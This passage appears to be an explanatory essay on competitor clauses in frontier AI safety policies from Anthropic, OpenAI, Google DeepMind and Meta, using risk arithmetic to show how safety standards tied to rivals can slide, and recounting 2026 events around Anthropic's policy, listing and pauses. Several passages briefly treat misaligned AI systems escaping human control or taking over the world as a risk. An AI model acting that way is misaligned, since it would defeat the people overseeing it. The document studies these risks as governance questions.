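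When such reasoning plays a major role, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. These safeguards are useful because someone would have to make the engineers' argument in writing to people whose job includes rejecting such arguments.

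But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If those risks are unavoidable, a release can't reduce them and, by the earlier formula, always adds to the total. A system with a 5% risk adds 3.8 percentage points if everyone else's risk is 24% but 2 points if it is 60%, so a company appears to add less risk as the rest of the industry becomes more dangerous. This kind of analysis can show that a release makes little difference or that its benefits are worth the added risk, but to show that the release makes the world safer, the company also needs evidence that other systems will become rarer or less dangerous as a result.

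### Promises that people relied on

Karnofsky, who described the deployment problem in 2022, argued for the new policy while at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and would prefer that the company set goals. He wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

The problems with the biological tests support his argument. In 2023 nobody knew what evidence they would have about 2026 models, and a company that makes a promise too early can end up having to spend its effort on the wrong safeguard. If the promise is also impossible to keep, the company will eventually break it, perhaps while rushing to release a product.

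thezvi thought it was right of Anthropic to announce the change before it needed to break its promises, but held that it had broken them all the same. People had made important decisions on the strength of those promises. In thezvi's view, the change made it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic in future, and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate.

A company that drops a promise because competition has made it inconvenient gives its rivals a reason to doubt its next one. The expected-value calculation should include this loss of trust, since agreements between companies depend partly on trust. In the engineers' example, an agreement with about a one in five chance of holding is as good as a successful release, so even a modest loss of trust could matter.

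In a second post two days later, thezvi called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. thezvi also pointed out that if Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are what safety requires, then by its own account, anything less from Anthropic is not enough, and cited Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic fell short of those recommendations even while ahead of its competitors, its experiment in governing itself would largely have failed.

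Anthropic could reply that the recommendations are meant to work only if everyone follows them. This is a good reply for security against theft, because a thief who can't steal from one company may steal from another. It is much weaker for misaligned AI, because a developer can make its own system less likely to take control of the world even if its rivals don't do the same.

### Clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

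In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached four conditions, each of which would take a good deal of evidence to satisfy.

| OpenAI's condition | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the risks have really changed | Tests of what the rival's system can do and how well its safeguards work |
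| Acknowledge the adjustment publicly | A statement of which safeguard is changing and why |
| Add no meaningful risk of severe harm overall | An estimate of total risk with and without the change, including other companies' responses |
| Remain more protective than the rival | The same tests on both systems, preferably by somebody independent |

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released a system, whereas the engineers want to act on a forecast. This makes the clause much harder to misuse, because a company can test a released system but can only guess about one that doesn't exist. The public acknowledgement should also prevent OpenAI from using the clause quietly.

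Google DeepMind had taken a similar position two months earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it noted that some precautions do society much less good if only one developer takes them. It therefore described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list conditions for relaxing them.

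Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison into its highest risk category, which covered models that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes. Once a rival's model enables the same catastrophe, a new model no longer does so uniquely. If two companies released equally dangerous models one after the other, the second model could therefore fall into a lower category than the first.

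Anthropic avoided this problem in one of its definitions. To decide whether a model can replace the experts needed for a new biological weapon, it compares a world with the model to one with only the best AI of 2023. That baseline stays the same no matter how many dangerous models other companies release.

### Testing the clauses against the inequality

A company that invokes OpenAI's clause knows that the rival has released its system, so both c and d are 100%. If the engineers' rival had already released its system, the total risk after they released their own would be 33.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.70). If they then relaxed their safeguards until their own risk was 25%, they would still be more protective than the rival, whose risk is 30%, but the total risk would rise to 47.5%.

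So the condition about staying more protective than the rival offers little protection. Nearly all the protection has to come from the condition about overall risk, which would rule out most relaxations if read strictly. If the engineers let their own risk rise from 5% to 8%, they can keep the total at 33.5% only by cutting the rival's risk to about 27.7%. They might do this by attracting users who would otherwise have used the more dangerous system, but they would need evidence that people had switched and that the switch made a catastrophe less likely.

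The clause is easier to defend for some kinds of harm. Suppose a terrorist wants help making a weapon and can get it from a rival's unprotected model. A filter on the engineers' model would keep the terrorist from using that model but wouldn't stop the attack. Removing the filter would then add very little risk and might spare thousands of honest biologists from refusals.

The calculation above treats the two systems as separate dangers, which is wrong for this case because both risks come from the same terrorist. Treating them as separate is much more accurate for systems that might escape human control, since a rival's misaligned system doesn't make the engineers' own system any less likely to go wrong. A competitor clause is therefore fairly reasonable for help that people can easily get elsewhere, but very hard to justify for the dangers of a system acting on its own.

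Even for misuse, the company has to check that the rival's model gives help as good as its own would, because a filter on a stronger model may still be blocking help that no other model offers.

### How a standard pegged to rivals can slide

Suppose five developers each run an independent 2% risk of catastrophe. Together they run a risk of

$$1-0.98^5 \approx 9.6\%$$

Each of the five developers can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to the total. Suppose one becomes careless and its risk rises to 10%. The total rises to 17%. The other four have competitor clauses, and each lets its own risk rise to 5%. Each is still half as risky as the careless developer, but the total is now 26.7%.

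Each of these four relaxations alone would have added about 2.5 percentage points, which a company might call no meaningful increase. Together they add 9.7 percentage points, more than the careless developer did. A company estimating the effect of its own relaxation therefore has to include the others that will follow its example.

The slide stops there if the careless developer stays at 10%. But it may also be watching the others, because regulators, staff and journalists judge it by comparison with them. Suppose the careful companies allow themselves 90% of its risk, and it thinks it can get away with 1.2 times theirs. If it starts at 10%, they move to 9%, it moves to 10.8%, they move to about 9.7%, and so on. Every round multiplies the risk by

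$$0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$$

Suppose that in each round a careless company takes 1.2 times the risk that careful companies currently accept, and the careful companies then allow themselves 90% of the careless company's risk. The risk they accept is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 each round, so it doubles after nine rounds. It keeps rising whenever this product is above 1, even though the careful companies are always safer than the careless one. If they allowed themselves only 80% of its risk, the product would be 0.96 and the risk they accept would not rise.

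Errors in judging rivals can lower the standard even if every company is equally careful. Suppose a developer has four rivals that each run a 10% risk, and its estimates of those risks have random errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points. On average, its highest estimate will be about 13.1%. If the developer keeps its own risk at 90% of that figure, it will run an 11.8% risk, which is higher than any rival's, while believing that it is safer than the worst of them.

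A company could prevent most of this by setting an upper limit on its own risk as well as comparing itself with rivals. It could also make every relaxation of its safety requirements expire after a few months unless an independent reviewer confirmed that the rival's system was still as dangerous. Neither measure needs the rival's cooperation, but both require the company to accept that it may sometimes lose business to a more reckless competitor, an outcome that competitor clauses are designed to avoid.

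Tying a safety standard to rivals' practices can also raise it. Anthropic promises to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if it could do so for similar effort or cost, and the promise does not firmly commit the company to any delay.

### What Anthropic told its investors

The Irish Times' *Anthropic says its AI technology ‘could pose catastrophic or existential risk’* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology "could pose catastrophic or existential risk to humanity". Companies have a legal incentive to list every possible risk in such documents, so the warning isn't a sudden admission. But few companies seek investment while warning that their product might kill the investors. Doing so makes sense only if the benefits are enormous or someone else would otherwise build something worse.

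The filing also affects the policy's commitments to delay. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a 10 November amendment in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner noted that this is compatible with Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, which concerned only that model, not the direction of the company's research.

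The same threshold defines a highly capable model. If Anthropic is about to develop one, whether it has promised to delay depends entirely on its competitors. OpenAI's best model was level with Anthropic's in October, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else would have such a model soon. It also couldn't easily show that all its competitors were careful. Its binding commitments to delay therefore probably didn't apply just when the danger that the policy was written for began to appear.

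At the end of November, Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei complaining about "costly delays" to the company's models. The delay is only weak evidence against thezvi's worry that the policy would bind nobody, because Anthropic could have chosen not to delay.

Shareholders may make that choice harder. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and its share sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest amount ever, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders' letter to investors mentioned a possible need to slow the growth of AI's abilities, especially when AI itself was speeding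 it up. An investor who buys shares after reading that has less reason to complain about a delay.

Critics weren't reassured. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies in the safety movement that had helped create it. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, stood outside its offices on the day of the listing. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he wanted Anthropic to refuse to let AI build its own successors, and accused it of planning to start as early as the following year. He thought only political action would slow the companies down.

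### From competitor clauses to shared rules

By then the companies were saying something similar. On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law because he didn't think voluntary measures would get wide compliance. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement. UA.News reports that they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

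OpenAI's plan would require each developer to show sufficient safeguards for its own system before passing each capability threshold. This is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 clause, which let the company lower its own requirements in response to a rival's carelessness. Under the plan, a careless rival would have to stop until it met the standard. The argument for release would then lose its first premise, because the rival couldn't lawfully build the more dangerous system.

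That works only for rivals within the law's reach. If the rival is in another country, an American law could hold the engineers back and leave c at 80%. The companies would probably ask for an exception, which would be a competitor clause with the force of law. Legislators would then have to decide what evidence of a foreign rival's progress was good enough, and whether to accept it from a company that wanted to go ahead.
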